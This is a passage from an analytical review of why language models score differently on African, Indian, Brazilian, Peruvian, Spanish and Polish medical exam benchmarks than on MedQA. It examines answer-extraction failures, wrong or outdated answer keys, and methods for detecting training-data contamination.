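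Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to the questions being more recent. The models may have been trained on the older questions, but MedBullets may also have started writing harder questions, or it may pick its trickier ones to post on social media. Its cases are also longer, averaging 163 words and symbols against 137 in MedQA. By 2026 the MedBullets questions had been online for years, and the reconstruction test suggests that current models are about as familiar with them as with the older sets. For the 2026 models, greater difficulty therefore seems a more likely explanation than recency.

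Both comparisons included Meta's Llama 3 70B, which lost 8.2 points on MedBullets (Chen and colleagues) and 4.3 points on AfriMed-QA (Olatunji and colleagues). The MedBullets figure has a margin of error of almost 6 points, so this doesn't show that the American set is harder. But since the model lost about 8 points on new American questions, regional differences are hardly needed to explain a loss of about 4 on African ones.

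The difference between the two gaps shouldn't be treated as the effect of region, because AfriMed-QA may not be exactly as hard as MedBullets in every way unrelated to Africa. If its questions are shorter and more factual, they may be easier, and an ordinary-looking gap could hide a real weakness in local medicine. The control does show that the size of the gap isn't enough to determine whether region affects the scores.

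### A larger gap on Indian questions

MedMCQA involves a change of region, and its gaps are larger than AfriMed-QA's. The fourteen models lost 8.0 to 17.8 points on it, with an average of 12.2. The best models score only 83.8%.

MedMCQA and MedQA differ in both region and question type, so comparing them is a poor way to test the effect of either. A typical MedMCQA question tests a single fact from one of 21 subjects, while almost all MedQA questions describe a patient. The gap is therefore weak evidence that the models know less about medicine as Indian doctors practise it. MedMCQA also has more questions that none of the twelve paired models answered correctly (4.8%, against 0.9% on MedQA). Those questions alone could account for up to 4 points of each model's gap, and some of them may have faulty answer keys.

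Nananukul and Kejriwal reprint expert scores from earlier work: 87% on MedQA and 90% on MedMCQA. If those figures are right, experts don't find the Indian questions harder, and the models have a weakness that experts don't share. The figures call for caution, though, because human scores vary a lot with who sits the test. The same source also gives a lower pass mark for MedMCQA (50%) than for MedQA (60%), which suggests that ordinary candidates do find it harder.

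PubMedQA shows why a human comparison matters. The best model scored 81.6% on it, 13 points below its MedQA score, and geography is not a plausible explanation for the difference. Experts score 78% on PubMedQA, which is also 9 points below their MedQA score. AfriMed-QA results would be much easier to interpret if a group of doctors had taken both it and MedQA under the same conditions.

### Brazil's national exam

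A test from another region doesn't have to produce a gap. Brazil's ENAMED is a national exam that assesses medical education, and its questions follow Brazilian national guidelines. da Silva, Roeder and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Large Language Models on the Brazilian National Medical Education Examination*, gave the 2026 exam to seventeen models in Portuguese. They ran each model five times and shuffled the questions and options each time. These are the scores of the ten models in their main group, on 99 valid questions:

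| Model | ENAMED 2026 |
|---|---|
| Charcot | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 | 94.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 91.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.9% |
| Grok 4 | 88.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.2-Exp | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 73.7% |

Charcot is a Brazilian medical system from Voa Health, which has not disclosed how the system works. Charcot's lead over the best general models was not statistically significant.

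The researchers didn't run MedQA, so we have to calculate the gaps with MedQA scores from other sources. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) reports MedQA scores of 95.8% for GPT-5 and 91.0% for GPT-4o. Vals AI measured 96.3% for GPT-5. GPT-5 therefore scored only 1.5 to 2 points lower on the Brazilian exam than on MedQA, and GPT-4o scored 0.1 points lower. If we instead use GPT-4o's 88.1% on MedQA from the AfriMed-QA study, it did almost 3 points better on the Brazilian exam.

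Because there are only 99 questions, GPT-4o's gap has a margin of error of about 6 points either way, but a gap of 9 points still looks unlikely. The intervals that da Silva and colleagues publish are much narrower because they reflect only how much each model's score varied over repeated runs of the same exam. The exam is newer than GPT-4o, so the model probably hadn't seen the questions in training. It still did about as well as on MedQA, even though the exam was in another language and written for another health system. So a new test from a new region doesn't always produce a drop like the 9 points GPT-4o lost on the African questions. Perhaps ENAMED is an easier exam, since it is meant to check whether medical schools have taught their students what they should know.

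The other seven models, which were open-weight or small, scored from 47.5% (Gemma 3 4B) to 82.2% (GPT-OSS 120B). GPT-OSS 120B scored 90.6% on MedQA in tests by Nananukul and Kejriwal, a gap of about 8 points with a margin of error almost as large. Its MedBullets gap was 6.4 points. Gemma 3 4B's gap was only about 3 points because its MedQA score was also low, at 50.7% according to its developer, Google.

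### Specialist exams in Peru and Spain

Peru shows how much the answer can depend on which exam one picks. *PeruMedQA* (Carrillo-Larco, Lovón Melgarejo and colleagues, 2025) contains 8,380 Spanish-language questions from exams that Peruvian doctors took between 2018 and 2025 to enter specialist training. Two general exams, Test A and Test B, are for doctors who want to become specialists. Each of the others covers a single field, such as psychiatry or radiology, and is for specialists who want to train further. The researchers tested ten medical models, most of them small enough to run in a clinic with little computing power.

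Google's MedGemma 27B was the best overall. It scored 87.4% on Test B and 89.3% in psychiatry, but only 77.3% in neurosurgery and 76.1% in radiology. Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* lists the model's MedQA score as 87.7% when it answers each question once. The gap is close to zero on the general exam, slightly negative in psychiatry and almost 12 points in radiology. Nananukul and Kejriwal measured the same model at 92.0% on MedQA, which would add about 4 points to each gap without changing the spread between specialties. All these exams come from the same country and examining body, so region alone can't explain the differences between them.

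OpenBioLLM 70B also scored 85.6% on the Peruvian psychiatry exams, which consist of specialist questions in Spanish. This supports the suspicion that its 58.6% on MedQA, in the AfriMed-QA comparison, was too low.

Most models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got less than 60% of the Peruvian questions right. Carrillo-Larco and colleagues trained one of them, MedGemma 4B, on the exams from before 2025, and it then did about as well as the much larger OpenBioLLM 70B. But several of the results they highlight, including 83% on the 2024 paediatrics exam, come from years included in that training. Only the 2025 exams fairly test whether training on a country's past exams helps.

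For Spain there are results from newer models. The HealMed Research Team (2026), in *HealMed*, tested fourteen models on matched questions in nine languages. The sources included MedQA and two sets from Spanish exams for specialist posts, HeadQA and MedExpQA. The English versions of all three are the most useful here, because they take language out of the comparison:

| Model | MedQA | HeadQA | MedExpQA |
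|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 96.0% | 93.3% |
| o4-mini | 98.7% | 96.0% | 92.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 94.7% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0% | 90.7% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.0% | 90.7% | 93.3% |

On average, these five models scored 0.8 points lower on HeadQA than on MedQA, and 1.9 points lower on MedExpQA than on MedQA. Each source supplied only 75 questions, so one question is worth 1.3 points and a single model's gap could be off by 7 or 8 points. Claude Sonnet 5's better results on the Spanish exams may well be luck. The averages are somewhat steadier and suggest that any gap between American and Spanish exams is now small for strong models.

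The other nine models in *HealMed*, which are open or medically specialised, scored higher on the Spanish exams than on MedQA, by 6.5 points on HeadQA and 2.7 on MedExpQA. As with the small models that did better on AfriMed-QA, this may be because they do poorly on MedQA's long cases. One sample HeadQA question, by contrast, only requires knowing which kind of muscle a motor end-plate connects to. The models could answer with only a letter, which left little room to work through a case.

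### Licensing exams worldwide

A meta-analysis can cover more countries because it pools the results of many studies. *Performance of ChatGPT and Large Language Models on Medical Licensing Exams Worldwide* (Kasagga, Sapkota and colleagues, 2025) combined 120 evaluations from 41 studies. The models range from GPT-3.5 to o1 and DeepSeek-R1, so the results are already dated. The researchers compared each exam with the USMLE, allowing for the fact that studies in different countries tested different models.

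After that adjustment, scores were 7.7 points lower on the Chinese exam, 7.3 lower on the Japanese exam and 14.7 lower on the Iranian exam. They were 7.1 points higher on the German exam and 7.5 higher on the Peruvian exam. Scores on the exams from the United Kingdom, Taiwan, Chile, Poland and Belgium did not differ significantly. GPT-4o's gap on AfriMed-QA would not be unusual among these differences, but neither study pool in the available meta-analyses includes an African exam.

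Some of these estimates are based on very little data. The Iranian result comes from one study of GPT-4 on 200 questions translated from Persian into English. The Peruvian result comes from two studies with 180 questions each. When Kasagga and colleagues grouped the results by language, they found similar differences, with Chinese 8.0 points and Japanese 7.2 points below English. They can't separate country from language, because the Chinese exam is in Chinese and the Japanese one is in Japanese. They also found a lot of variation that neither the model nor the exam explained.

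*Performance of large language models in medical licensing examinations* (Nouri, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2025) pooled 36 studies from 2023 and 2024 and reached a different conclusion about language. Average accuracy ranged from 62% in Polish to 77% in German, but the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison doesn't seem to allow for which models each study used, although GPT-4 averaged 81% and GPT-3.5 only 60%. A language tested mostly with GPT-3.5 would therefore look harder than it is. The adjusted estimates from Kasagga and colleagues are probably the better guide, at least for China and Japan, where they had several studies.

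### What newer models score on AfriMed-QA

There seem to be no published AfriMed-QA scores for the best models of 2026, though some results may exist on the project's leaderboard, to which anyone can submit a model. The results in Asiedu's post about the work of Olatunji and colleagues date from May 2025. A public catalogue at Stanford holds item-by-item answers to AfriMed-QA from 31 models or model versions and lists the dataset as not yet saturated, but the catalogue page doesn't give the models' names or scores.

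Google does report AfriMed-QA scores for its own 2025 models, but on a test set of only 25 questions:

| Model | MedQA | AfriMed-QA (25 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 50.7% | 48% |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.4% | 52% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.9% | 72% |
| MedGemma 27B, text only | 89.8% | 84% |
| MedGemma 27B, text and images | 87.0% | 72% |

These figures aren't enough to establish whether the gap has closed. Each question is worth 4 percentage points, so the 12-point difference between the two versions of MedGemma 27B is three questions. The margin of error on the 84% score is about 14 points either way. Google also used AfriMed-QA in developing MedGemma.

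Results on other question sets suggest that the AfriMed-QA gap may have either shrunk with newer models or stayed about the same. GPT-4's gap was 12.4 points on both MedBullets, in the 2024 study, and MedMCQA, based on 2023 figures. GPT-5.6 Luna's gap is 5.5 points on MedBullets but still 10.9 on MedMCQA. Newer models can apparently answer many of the harder American cases, but their gap on the Indian questions is almost as large as before. If GPT-4o missed African questions because it lacked knowledge or reasoned badly, the AfriMed-QA gap has probably shrunk much as the MedBullets gap did. If many of the lost points are due to wrong answer keys, better models won't recover them, and the gap may have stayed the same or even grown. Running a 2026 model on the 3,910 expert questions would be cheap and would largely settle which of these happened.

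The table below compares AfriMed-QA with the other exams. The gaps for ENAMED and Peru combine scores from different teams, so a difference of a few points means little. The licensing-exam gaps are measured against several kinds of USMLE questions, not just MedQA.

| Question set | Author | Language | Age of questions | Gap in points | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AfriMed-QA, expert questions | African medical professors | English | published 2024 | 8.9 for GPT-4o; 5.1 on average for the strongest seven | 2023–2024 |
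| MedBullets | US study site | English | 2022–2023 | 5.5 to 16.2 | fourteen, 2024–2026 |
| MedMCQA | Indian entrance examiners | English | 2022 or earlier | 8.0 to 17.8 | the same fourteen |
| ENAMED | Brazilian national examiners | Portuguese | 2026 | 0.1 for GPT-4o; 1.5 to 2 for GPT-5; about 8 for GPT-OSS 120B | 2024–2025 |
| PeruMedQA | Peru's medical residency council | Spanish | 2018–2025 | −1.6 to 11.6, depending on the exam | MedGemma 27B, 2025 |
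| HeadQA | Spanish examiners | English version | 2019 or earlier | 0.8 on average | five proprietary, 2025–2026 |
| MedExpQA | Spanish examiners | English version | 2024 or earlier | 1.9 on average | the same five |
| National licensing exams | each country's examiners | mostly the local language | varies | China 7.7; Japan 7.3; Iran 14.7; Germany −7.1; Peru −7.5 | GPT-3.5 to o1 and DeepSeek-R1 |

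## Checking the scoring and the answer key

A model can lose points on a regional test for reasons unrelated to medical knowledge. The scoring program may misread its answers, or the answer key may list the wrong option as correct. Either error creates a gap between US and regional scores if it affects one test more than the other. Both are easier to check than contamination or local knowledge, so it makes sense to check them first.

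### Unreadable answers

A language model answers in text, and a program then identifies which option the model chose. Researchers call this step answer extraction. The program usually searches for a fixed pattern, such as "Option B". If the model writes "The most appropriate next step is a chest X-ray", the program may find no letter and mark the answer wrong, even if a chest X-ray was the right choice.

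Olatunji and colleagues had this problem with Claude 3 Opus, which often started a sentence like that one instead of naming an option. They published counts of the answers their program failed to process. In one run, the prompt described the model as an experienced doctor in Africa, and OpenBioLLM 8B had 456 failures, Llama 3 8B had 191, Claude 3 Opus had 162 and GPT-4o had 11. With the plainer prompt used for the published scores, the highest count was 435.

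The paper doesn't give the number of questions behind these counts, but it was probably 3,000 or 3,910, the sizes of the two AfriMed-QA sets. With either total, GPT-4o's 11 failures would lower its score by less than half a point, so unreadable answers are a poor explanation for its 8.9-point gap. They could matter a lot for Claude 3 Opus. Its 162 failures are 4 or 5% of its answers, and if it was right on those as often as on the rest, they lowered its score by 3 to 4 points, about the size of its whole 3.5-point gap between MedQA and AfriMed-QA. But the program may have failed just as often on its MedQA answers, in which case fixing the problem would raise both scores and leave the gap unchanged. We would need failure counts for both tests to know.

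Failure counts also leave out answers that a program misreads without reporting an error. A program that takes the first capital letter as the answer will read "A patient with these findings needs surgery" as option A. The best way to catch these errors is to read about a hundred raw answers next to the letters the program recorded.

Longer answers give the program that extracts a model's choice more chances to make mistakes. When AfriMed-QA asked models to explain their choices, GPT-4o's score fell from 85.0% to 82.8% and Claude 3 Sonnet's from 73.3% to 68.9%. AfriMed-QA attributes the drop to extraction, but that is probably not the full explanation, since a few models, including OpenBioLLM 70B, scored higher with explanations.

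Readers can find some errors in the published numbers by recomputing the total from the subgroups. For example, Llama 3 405B's reported 26% on the Nigerian questions can't be right, because it would make the model's overall score 60% instead of 76.3%, and its gap about 21 points instead of 4.4. A misprint or a batch of unread answers could have caused the error.

### How a prompt changed the scores on Polish exams

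*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scoring setup alone can affect test scores. The study tested 21 models on 38,431 five-option questions from Polish exams for doctors, dentists, pharmacists and laboratory diagnosticians. Some of the exams also exist in English.

Every model ran twice. The first run used an earlier benchmark's prompt, which ended with the sample reply "Correct answer is B". The second used a shorter prompt without the sample and, where possible, the software running the model also constrained its output to the permitted answer symbols.

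Meditron3-70B, a medical model, went from an average of 16.8% to 55.8%. Eighteen of the 21 models improved, and the median change was about 5 points. The other three lost 1.4 points or less. These are four of the models on the final exam for medical graduates:

| Model | Polish, old setup | Polish, new setup | English, old setup | English, new setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meditron3-70B | 25.5% | 65.7% | 2.6% | 71.9% |
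| Qwen 3.5 9B | 74.4% | 75.9% | 2.4% | 78.5% |
| OpenBioLLM 70B | 59.2% | 67.5% | 74.7% | 73.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 87.7% | 87.1% | 87.8% | 87.5% |

Qwen 3.5 9B scored 72 points lower in English than in Polish under the old setup, but almost 3 points higher in English under the new one.

Lasik and colleagues attribute the low scores to bias, because models tended to copy the B from the sample reply. That probably explains some of the smaller changes, but it can't explain a score of 2.6%, since a model that answered B every time would get about 20%. Scores that far below guessing almost certainly mean the program couldn't read the answers. The team changed the prompt and the output rule together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

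Nobody would believe a score of 2.6%, so that kind of failure is fairly harmless. OpenBioLLM 70B's results are more worrying because they look reasonable. Under the old setup, the model scored 15 points lower in Polish than in English, which a reader could easily attribute to weak Polish. Under the new setup, the same model scored only 6 points lower.

Constrained output may lower a model's score on long questions, because a model that has to start with a letter can't work through the case in writing first. The alternative is to let the model write freely and use a more tolerant scoring program. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 61 models on a collection of 30 medical benchmarks, took this approach. In early trials, its scoring program marked correct choices as wrong because of formatting. Small models and medical models failed to follow the formatting instructions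 most often, but even GPT-5.1 sometimes wrote a paragraph when asked for a short answer.

The grader they built accepts any of these:

- the option's letter or number
- the exact text of the option
- the letter together with the text

It ignores differences in capitals, punctuation and spacing, and removes leftover reasoning from the start of the reply. It also tries to handle negation, so that a reply that rejects option B doesn't count as choosing it.

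A tolerant grader can also make mistakes, so it's worth scoring the same saved answers with both a strict grader and a tolerant one. If the gap changes, at least part of it came from how the graders extracted the answers. This takes little extra work because nobody has to run the models again.

### Wrong and outdated keys

Suppose the program reads every answer correctly, but a share e of the keys is wrong. A model that knows all the right answers loses a point on each of those questions, so the highest score it can get is about 1 − e. For a model with true accuracy a, the expected score is

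> a(1 − e) + e × m

where m is the chance that the model picks the same wrong option as the key. If the wrong keys are spread evenly over k options, m is (1 − a)/(k − 1).

Take a four-option American test with 2% wrong keys and a five-option regional test with 8%. The models in this invented example are equally good at both:

| True accuracy | US test, 2% wrong keys | Regional test, 8% wrong keys | Gap |
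|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.0% | 92.0% | 6.0 |
| 90% | 88.3% | 83.0% | 5.3 |
| 60% | 59.1% | 56.0% | 3.1 |

A gap of 5 or 6 points appears for strong models even though they know the regional medicine perfectly well.

Wrong keys alone could explain GPT-4o's lower score on AfriMed-QA than on MedQA if about 12% of the AfriMed-QA keys, or some 470 questions, were wrong. This assumes that 2% of MedQA's keys are wrong and that GPT-4o is equally good at both tests. By country, the figure would be about 3% for the Kenyan questions and 19% for the Nigerian ones. Only 20 professors wrote the whole set, so a few careless ones could make a large difference between countries, but 19% would be a very high error rate.

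For comparison, earlier work that Nananukul and Kejriwal cite estimates that 6.5% of the questions in MMLU, a large set of exam questions from many subjects, contain errors. Across ten common machine-learning test sets, an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong. Wrong answers in the key could therefore plausibly account for a few points of GPT-4o's gap, but they would have to be unusually common to account for all of it.

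MedQA's answer key probably has few errors. GPT-6.1 Sol missed 40 of the 1,273 test questions, so no more than about 3% of the keyed answers can be wrong, unless the model sometimes gave the same wrong answer as the key. The top AfriMed-QA scores are a little above 82%, so by the same reasoning as many as 18% of its keyed answers could be wrong, though an audit might find very few errors.

Keys can also go out of date. When a guideline changes, a once-correct answer becomes wrong, and a model that has learned the new guideline loses the point. In the Polish study, a senior physician reviewed 74 written answers that human and AI graders had judged differently. In three cases, the official answer contradicted current medical knowledge. The 74 cases were not a random sample, so they don't give an error rate for the exams. Since MedQA is older than AfriMed-QA, outdated keys may well lower the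 MedQA score more and make the gap look smaller than it is.

Some answer keys are not clearly right or wrong. One of the AfriMed-QA sample questions, about a woman with HIV and muscle weakness, offers both "polymyositis" and "myopathy" as diagnoses. The key is polymyositis, but myopathy means muscle disease, which includes polymyositis. A careful reader will usually pick the more specific option, but choosing "myopathy" is not much of a medical mistake.

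### The convergence check

Experts would need a long time to review 3,910 keys, but models can shorten the list. Several strong models take the test, and experts review the questions where most of them agree on one answer that is not the key. Wrong keys should be more common among these questions than in the rest of the test, because when a key is wrong, the models that answer correctly will all choose the same other answer.

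da Silva and colleagues used this check on Brazil's ENAMED exam. They flagged a question if at least three of their ten main models chose the same non-key option in all five runs. Nine of the 99 valid questions met this rule. On item 77, about the health knowledge of Indigenous peoples, all ten models chose B and the key was D. The exam authority later changed the key to B.

The scores in the study still use the original key, so each of the ten models should have one more point. This raises GPT-4o's score from 90.9% to 91.9%, almost 4 percentage points above the 88.1% that Olatunji and colleagues measured for it on MedQA. Voa Health, which makes the top-ranked model, funded the study, and three of the study's authors own shares in the company. These financial ties are a reason for caution about the ranking, but not about the correction to item 77, which the exam authority made itself.

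The number of flagged questions depends on how strict the rule is, and ranged from 5 to 20 under the other rules the team tried. Using weaker models lengthens the list without improving it. A separate group of seven open-weight or small models flagged 17 questions, most of them probably because weak models choose the same plausible wrong answer.

Nananukul and Kejriwal did something similar on four American and Indian sets. All twelve models in their main comparison missed the same 107 of the 3,076 questions. On 94 of these, at least eight models gave the same non-key answer. Some of the MedMCQA questions have garbled options. One PubMedQA question is whether the Barthel index, a score of how well patients manage daily activities, is by itself an adequate measure of outcome after a stroke. The key is "yes", but all twelve models answered "no".

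They then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, audit the answer keys for 612 questions: the 107 that every model missed, 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 randomly chosen ones that every model got right. The auditor chose its own answer before judging the key, and didn't see how the other models had answered. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, then reviewed each objection.

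After review, 125 keys were still suspected of being wrong, outdated or ambiguous: 65 of the 107, 60 of the 445 and none of the 60. That is about 4% of all the questions in the four sets, though the audit didn't cover most of them. Leaving out the 125 suspect questions raised every model's score by 2 to 3 points and barely changed the ranking. Bad keys may therefore not matter much for choosing between models on one test, but 2 or 3 points is a lot when measuring the gap between scores on two tests.

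No clinician checked those 125 keys. The auditor is a language model and may make the same mistakes as the models it was checking, so the 4% is a rough estimate.

AfriMed-QA seems to have no published check of this kind. Starting one would take little work, since Stanford's public catalogue already holds 31 models' answers to each question. The expert review would take longer, especially because the professors gave no explanations for their answers.

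### When the models agree and are wrong

The check works only if models are usually right when they give the same answer. But they are trained on much the same text, so agreement among ten models is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten doctors who answered independently. If most of that text describes American or European practice, the models will tend to make the same mistakes about practice elsewhere.

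This seems to have happened in Brazil. Item 100 of ENAMED asks which patients need high-risk prenatal care. Seven of the ten models chose a twin pregnancy in which each twin has its own placenta and sac. The keyed answer was malaria in the third trimester, which da Silva and colleagues treat as correct, citing the health ministry's manual. DeepSeek V3.2-Exp, the second-weakest model overall, was one of the two that got it right. On item 33, about a patient who had abandoned tuberculosis treatment, seven models again agreed on an answer that differed from the key. For such a patient, the ministry advises ordering a culture and testing for drug resistance when two earlier tests disagree, but several models recommended restarting standard treatment or repeating one of the tests.

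On a list of flagged items, both questions look just like item 77. Deleting every flagged question would remove one question with a wrong key, but also some of the best evidence that the models don't know Brazilian practice. The gap would then shrink because valid questions had been removed. This is a serious risk on a regional test, because the models are most likely to agree on a wrong answer when a question is about local practice.

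The reviewers therefore need to be clinicians who practise in the country and have its guidelines available. It also helps if they answer each question before seeing the key or the models' choice. Experts' grading needs checking too. In the Polish study, six experts graded the models' written answers, and the team dropped one expert's grades because that person differed so much from the others on a set of control questions.

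Both tests should go through the same review. If experts correct only the regional test's keys in the models' favour, the regional score goes up while MedQA's errors remain, and the gap between the scores looks smaller than it is.

The check also misses a wrong key when the models give different answers or when they choose the keyed answer. The second problem may affect MedQA more than a newer test, because a model whose training data included MedQA's questions and answers may have learned the wrong keys and will then score points for repeating them.

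## Testing for contamination

A model trained on MedQA can repeat the benchmark's answers, both correct and wrong, without having learned the underlying medicine. MedQA is older and better known than AfriMed-QA, so contamination could raise a model's MedQA score without affecting its AfriMed-QA score.

A short calculation shows how much memory it would take to produce GPT-4o's gap. Suppose the model's real accuracy on unseen questions is 79.3% on both tests, and that it gets every memorised question right. If it has memorised a share f of MedQA, then

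> 79.3 + f × (100 − 79.3) = 88.1

and f is about 43%, or some 540 questions. This assumes that the memorised questions are as hard as the rest. To explain the whole gap, contamination would have to be very common, and a test for it should have a good chance of noticing.

### How test questions get into training data

Developers train language models on text copied from the web, where medical exam questions are easy to find. MedQA's questions came from study sites, and *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such questions keep spreading through exam-preparation sites, forums and research data repositories. Few developers publish their training text, but *Dolma* (2024) describes a collection of three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) that anyone can search. For several general benchmarks, including a well-known set of programming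 problems, more than 90% of the test questions appeared in it.

Some exposure to benchmark questions is deliberate. According to the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025), Google trained its medical models on 9,275 questions from MedQA's training split and 182,806 from MedMCQA, the Indian entrance-exam set. It also used a larger model to write about 200,000 new questions, giving it five random questions from the training sets as examples each time. This is within the rules because the test split is not used. But a synthetic question can closely resemble a test question without sharing a sentence with it, and a search for matching text will not find the resemblance.

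### Seeing the question without the answer

A model trained on a question without its answer still has to work out the answer, so it matters whether the answer is online as well as the question. Lasik and colleagues searched the web for questions from two Polish exams held in autumn 2023, the final exam for medical graduates and the board exam for specialists. For the graduate exam, they had a language model read 194 of the pages returned. It found the question on 169 of them and the correct answer on only 36. Many of the pages belonged to paid study sites that show the question to everyone but the answer only to subscribers. For the specialist exam, they found no page with both the question and the answer.

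MedQA's answers are easier to find online. Wang and colleagues report that Google's Gemini Deep Research, a system that searches the web while it works, opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 sampled MedQA questions. Another system, Tongyi DeepResearch, did so for only 34 of all 1,273, so the figure depends heavily on how a system searches. Still, if answers to around 60% of MedQA are online, a model could have memorised 43% of them.

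Web search can also contaminate a test while it is running. On the longer half of the MedMCQA questions, Tongyi DeepResearch scored 72.5% without web search and 87.3% with it. Its searches returned the published answer to about a quarter of those questions. Some of the gain surely came from looking up medicine, as a doctor might. But scores used to measure a gap between tests should come from models with web search switched off, because a widely copied test has more of its answers online than a new regional one.

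### Searching the training text

A developer can search its own training text for the test questions. For Med-PaLM 2, Singhal and colleagues counted a question as overlapping if all of it, or at least 512 characters in a row (roughly 85 words, more than half of a typical MedQA case), appeared anywhere in the training text. They left out the answer options because websites order and format them differently, so including them would miss matches. Their count therefore includes questions that appeared without an answer.

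A search for long runs of matching text can prove that a question was in the training data, but it misses reworded questions. If someone changes "A 34-year-old woman comes to the clinic" to "A woman in her thirties sees her doctor" and rewords the rest in the same way, the search finds no match, although the case and the answer are the same.

Searching for shorter runs of words catches more rewrites but also more false matches. *MedAgent-R1* (2026), which describes a medical model, used runs of eight words and found an overlap of 0.12% with MedQA. A second search, for similar meaning, flagged 12 pairs of training and test questions across all the paper's benchmarks, but 8 of them shared only stock phrases about a patient's age and sex. Both searches covered only the medical examples the developers had added, not the web text the underlying model was trained on earlier.

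*MedPsy* (2026) is more useful here because it reports overlap for both benchmarks: 0.24% of MedQA questions and 0.26% of AfriMed-QA questions. Removing those questions lowers the 4-billion-parameter MedPsy model's MedQA score from 84.39% to 84.36% and its AfriMed-QA score from 71.50% to 71.44%, which leaves the gap between the two scores at 12.9 points.

The same check flagged 11.5% of the health questions in MMLU, the large general exam set. Without them, MedPsy-4B's score fell by 1.1 points, and the scores of the four Google and Alibaba models in the same comparison fell by between 0.8 and 2.9 points. The flagged questions were probably easier than the rest, or else every model had been trained on them. A lower score on unflagged questions is therefore weak evidence of contamination unless the scores of models with different training data hold steady.

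### Asking for the exact words

Most developers keep their training text secret, so outsiders have to test the model itself. One method is to give the model the first half of a question and have it write the rest. If it reproduces the patient's exact blood results from the missing half, the question was almost certainly in its training text. *MedFact* (2025), a benchmark of Chinese medical texts, used this method on every text in the set.

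Some endings are predictable, though, so Nananukul and Kejriwal used two prompts on 180 questions from MedQA, MedBullets and MedMCQA. One named the dataset and asked for the exact text, and the other only asked the model to finish a medical exam question. Naming the dataset should help a model that has memorised it. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match, average similarity to the real ending across twelve models was 22.4 with the name and 22.3 without. Of 2,160 completions for each prompt, 10 with the name and 4 without came close to the original wording.

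Current models therefore seem to have memorised few of these questions word for word, but they may still have memorised answers. Similarly, a student who has worked through a practice book can rarely recite its questions but will often recognise one and remember which option was right.

In 2024, Chen and colleagues hid one of a question's wrong options and asked the model to supply it. A wrong option is harder to work out than the right one, so an exact match suggests that the model has memorized the question. GPT-4 supplied the exact option for 5.6% of MedQA questions and Llama 3 70B for 3.1%. Nananukul and Kejriwal cite earlier work in which GPT-4 did so for 57% of MMLU questions, so the method can produce a high rate when a test is contaminated.

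Jin and colleagues may have lowered those rates when they built MedQA by deleting one wrong answer from each question. A model that memorized the original question may name that deleted answer instead of the one hidden in the test. Doubling GPT-4's rate to allow for this would still give only 11%, far below the 43% needed for contamination to explain GPT-4o's gap. GPT-4o is a later model and may have been trained on more of the questions, but these results don't suggest that it memorized that many. GPT-4's low rate is also evidence against the idea that it did so much worse on MedBullets because it was already familiar with MedQA.

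### Picking out the original wording

The Data Contamination Quiz tests recognition, which is easier than recall. For each test question, another language model writes several versions with small changes in wording, and the model under test has to pick the original. If it picks correctly much more often than it would by guessing, it may have seen the questions before.

Lasik and colleagues gave the quiz to six models, using 200 questions from each of three years of the Polish final exams in medicine and dentistry. The result is a range whose lower figure corrects for guessing and for a tendency to pick certain answer positions, and whose upper figure is the highest uncorrected score.

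| Model | 2026 exams | 2020 exams | 2015 exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 12.5–23.5% | 13.5–19.0% | 17.0–24.5% |
| PLLuM 12B | 18.0–20.0% | 10.4–26.5% | 13.5–19.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.5–18.0% | 18.5–19.0% | 17.5–18.0% |
| Meditron3 70B | 11.0–13.0% | 10.5–12.5% | 9.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 9.6–10.5% | 5.5–6.0% | 8.6–9.5% |
| MedGemma 27B | 4.7–9.5% | 3.3–12.0% | 6.6–15.5% |

The 2026 column is the most informative because those exams are too recent for the models to have trained on them, so readings of 5 to 24% must have some other cause. The original may read more naturally than the rewrites, and Polish examiners reuse some questions from year to year. The 2015 and 2020 readings aren't well above the 2026 ones, as they would be if the older exams had leaked widely. With 200 questions per year, the quiz could still miss a difference of a few points.

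A low reading on the quiz is less reassuring for a regional question set. *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (2026) notes that the quiz's standard prompt names the dataset, and a little-known name may not help a model remember anything. A model could have seen AfriMed-QA's questions many times on pages that never mention the dataset.

Other methods use the probabilities that a model assigns to each word. One of them, CoDeC, measures how well the model predicts a question alone and then after reading another question from the same set. The extra question usually helps with unfamiliar material, so if it doesn't help, the model may already know the set. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested CoDeC and two similar methods on 25 models, using test sets that included MedQA. Only 201 of 335 checks were correct. CoDeC often couldn't distinguish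 the part of a dataset that a model had trained on from a similar part that it hadn't. Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that a developer's open record of its training data is better evidence than any of these methods. Many commercial models also don't reveal the probabilities that the methods need.

All these tests need a comparison with a model or a set of questions where contamination is impossible. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) shows why, using questions about medical images. Several medical models showed signs of having trained on one of the benchmarks, but so did BLIP-2, an older general model that could hardly have trained on the same medical data.

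### Reconstructing a question from its options

Nananukul and Kejriwal ran the largest test of this kind on current models. They showed each of twelve models only a question's four options and asked it to reconstruct the question. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged whether the result matched the original. The test used 2,576 questions from MedQA, MedMCQA and MedBullets.

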